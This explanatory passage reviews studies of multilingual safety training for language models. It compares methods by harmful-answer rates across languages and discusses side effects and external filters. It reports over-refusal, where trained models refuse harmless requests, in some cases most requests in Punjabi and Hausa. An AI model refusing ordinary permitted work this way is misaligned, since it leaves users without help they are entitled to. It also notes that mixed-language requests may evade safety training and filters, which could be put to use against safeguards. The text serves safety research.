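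Adding languages to safety training doesn't guarantee that it works equally well in all of them. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in MultiJail, a multilingual safety benchmark, that got a harmful answer.

| Method | English | Chinese | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
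| No extra training | 14.6 | 20.3 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 37.8 |
| Imitating safe replies | 12.7 | 9.8 | 31.4 | 31.8 | 39.4 |
| Standard preference tuning (DPO) | 6.4 | 3.2 | 15.9 | 22.9 | 37.1 |
| Multilingual preference tuning (MPO) | 2.2 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 12.4 | 10.8 |
| Training safety pathways | 1.3 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 10.8 | 5.7 |

Standard preference tuning cut the Chinese rate by more than four-fifths but left the Swahili rate almost unchanged. MPO, a method designed for multilingual safety that uses a well-trained language as a guide for the others, did much better in Swahili. Even with MPO, though, the Bengali and Swahili rates were about five times the English rate.

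Safety training is hardest to do in the languages where it is most needed. According to Miao and colleagues, methods that align one language at a time generally need many high-quality replies and a separate round of training for each language. Neuwinger and colleagues write that recruiting native speakers for this work is slow and expensive, and that human safety testers rarely cover low-resource languages at scale.

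In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang and colleagues found severe mistranslations in the MultiJail benchmark. Comparing methods within one language is therefore more reliable than comparing languages, since every method is tested on the same faulty requests. Zhang and colleagues also found requests that were unusually unsafe in a particular language despite a perfect translation, which native speakers traced to culture-specific wording or concepts. More translated training examples might not help much with these requests.

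All the tests in the table used one language at a time, so they don't show whether any of these methods works on mixed-language requests.

### Training the pathways that languages share

The last row of the table is Miao and colleagues' own method. They argue that harmful requests in Swahili often fail to trigger the refusal mechanism that the model already has for English. In one of their examples, a model correctly answers a general-knowledge question and then fulfils a harmful request in the same language, so it must have been able to read that language at least partly.

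Their method has four steps:

1. Find the neurons that contribute to refusals of harmful requests but not to ordinary answers.
2. Find connections between these neurons across neighbouring layers, either because they tend to be active together or because a change in one affects the other. These connections form a language's safety pathways.
3. Compare the pathways for English with those for each other language. The ones in common are the shared safety pathways.
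4. Train the model on harmful requests and safe replies, in English and in translation, but change only the parameters that belong to the English safety pathways, which include the shared ones.

Intervening on the shared pathways affected refusals in other languages far more than intervening on the same number of random pathways, so the shared pathways seem to play a causal role. Languages that share more of these pathways with English also tended to have stronger refusals before any training.

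To check whether the choice of pathways matters for the repair, the researchers also trained random sets of pathways of the same size. They tried training all the parameters, and they tried LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters. They compared the methods by their average rate of harmful answers on MultiJail.

| What was trained | Gemma 2 9B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
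|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 | 28.1 | 31.9 |
| Random pathways | 9.6 | 26.9 | 9.0 |
| All parameters | 8.7 | 24.5 | 8.9 |
| LoRA | 2.5 | 24.9 | 5.9 |
| Safety pathways | 2.5 | 8.3 | 5.0 |

Miao and colleagues conclude that success depends on which parts of the model are trained rather than on how many parameters change, but only the Qwen result strongly supports this, because no other method worked on that model. For Llama, training random pathways achieved about 85% of the same improvement, which suggests that most of it came from the training examples. For Gemma, LoRA did equally well.

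For each of five languages, they also trained Gemma on the others and measured how often it gave harmful answers in the one left out. On MultiJail, the rate fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali, from 10.2% to 1.9% in Korean, from 9.2% to 4.4% in Hungarian, from 4.4% to 2.9% in Afrikaans and from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali.

The improvement in all five languages suggests that the training strengthens something they have in common. The size of the effect is less certain. In the paper's comparison of training methods on the same benchmark, the untrained Gemma had a rate of 20.3% in Bengali, not 13.0%. The main text does not explain this difference of about seven points, which is larger than the Bengali improvement.

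The method reduced ability little, if at all. On MGSM, Llama's average rose from 40.7% to 40.9% and Qwen's from 34.1% to 35.3%. On a multilingual version of MMLU, Llama lost less than half a point. Scores in individual languages could still have fallen, and neither test measures over-refusal. Like the other refusal training, the method was tested on one language at a time. A mixed-language request might activate the pathways of both languages or of neither.

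### Training with templates

Neuwinger and colleagues mainly wanted to produce safety training data for many languages without writing it all by hand. They started with 2,500 harmful English requests and separated the wording of each from the details that make it harmful. For example, a question about removing a stain can be worded almost exactly like one about destroying evidence. They translated the wording and had a language model supply details that suit each language, some harmful and some harmless. Other models checked the results for meaning and fluency.

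The harmless versions are the most useful part for controlling over-refusal. A model that sees only harmful requests during safety training may learn to refuse anything with similar wording. When the training also includes similarly worded harmless requests that the model should answer, it has to learn to distinguish the two.

The training had two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on refusals of the harmful requests, helpful answers to the harmless ones, and general instruction data. The second was preference tuning on the models' own replies. The next table shows four models before and after both stages. The safety columns are averages over many languages on requests from a source not used in training, and GSM8K measures maths in English.

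| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Apertus improved on both safety measures. Olmo's rate of harmful answers fell by 18.6 percentage points, but its refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 17.1 points, which is a poor trade-off if harmless requests are much more common. After the first stage alone, it had refused 28.4% of harmless requests, so preference tuning reversed some of the increase in refusals, but not all of it.

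Over-refusal rates also depend on the test. Llama's rate hardly changed in the table, but on OR-Bench, a separate over-refusal benchmark, it rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Some refusals in both tests may be justified. A judge model classified about a fifth of the OR-Bench requests as harmful, and human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels in the new data, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones.

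All four models lost between 6.8 and 15.5 points of accuracy in maths. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the quality of their general instruction data may be responsible. Llama 3.1 8B lost 15.5 points in this experiment but nothing on MGSM when Miao and colleagues trained its safety pathways. The narrower training looks attractive by comparison, though the two experiments used different data and tests.

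These figures give little information about side effects in individual languages, because GSM8K is in English and the over-refusal rates are averages. The side effects can be very uneven, as they were for the models that refused or failed to help with most harmless prompts in Punjabi and Hausa. A developer who looked only at an average over 44 languages could easily miss that a model had become useless in one of them.

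The training covered 44 languages and the evaluation 60. Neuwinger and colleagues report that languages absent from training improved almost as much as those included, which is consistent with Miao and colleagues' results for the languages left out of their experiment's training.

In the same study, replacing generic details with local organisations, events or institutions lowered the rate of harmful answers for five of seven models, although the explanation from unfamiliar wording would predict an increase. But with the wording held fixed, the two kinds of detail exposed different failures, and fewer than half of the requests that drew a harmful answer with either kind did so with both. Local details are therefore worth including in safety training even if they don't produce more harmful answers on average.

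These tests, too, used one language at a time. The checks on the training data required each request to stay in its target language, so the models were trained on few natural mixtures. Researchers could add mixed-language versions of both the harmful and the harmless requests. They would need the harmless ones to tell whether the model had merely learned to refuse mixed text.

### Filters outside the model

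A developer can also leave the model unchanged and rely on a separate filter to screen requests and replies. This can't reduce the model's maths ability, and the developer can update the filter without retraining the model. But the filter can block harmless messages, which to the user is the same as over-refusal.

A filter also has to work in the language of the text it checks. Neuwinger and colleagues mention two efforts to produce multilingual training data for filters, *PolyGuard* and *CultureGuard*. *CultureGuard* adapts examples to different cultures. A filter that checks replies also has to handle unintelligible text, and *AfriGuard*'s separate ratings for safety and language quality help with this.

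When a request mixes languages but the model replies in plain English, checking the reply with an English filter can detect harmful content that the filter would have missed in the request. This doesn't work if the reply also mixes languages, or if the reply is harmful because it is friendly but doesn't address the user's distress.

There is little evidence about how well filters handle mixed text, but ShieldGemma missed some mixed-language image prompts that it flagged in English translation. Translating each message before filtering would probably help the filter catch many of these, as translation helped Banerjee and colleagues' models. A filter that performs well on Hausa and English separately would still need to be tested on messages that combine them, including harmless ones to measure how many it blocks by mistake.
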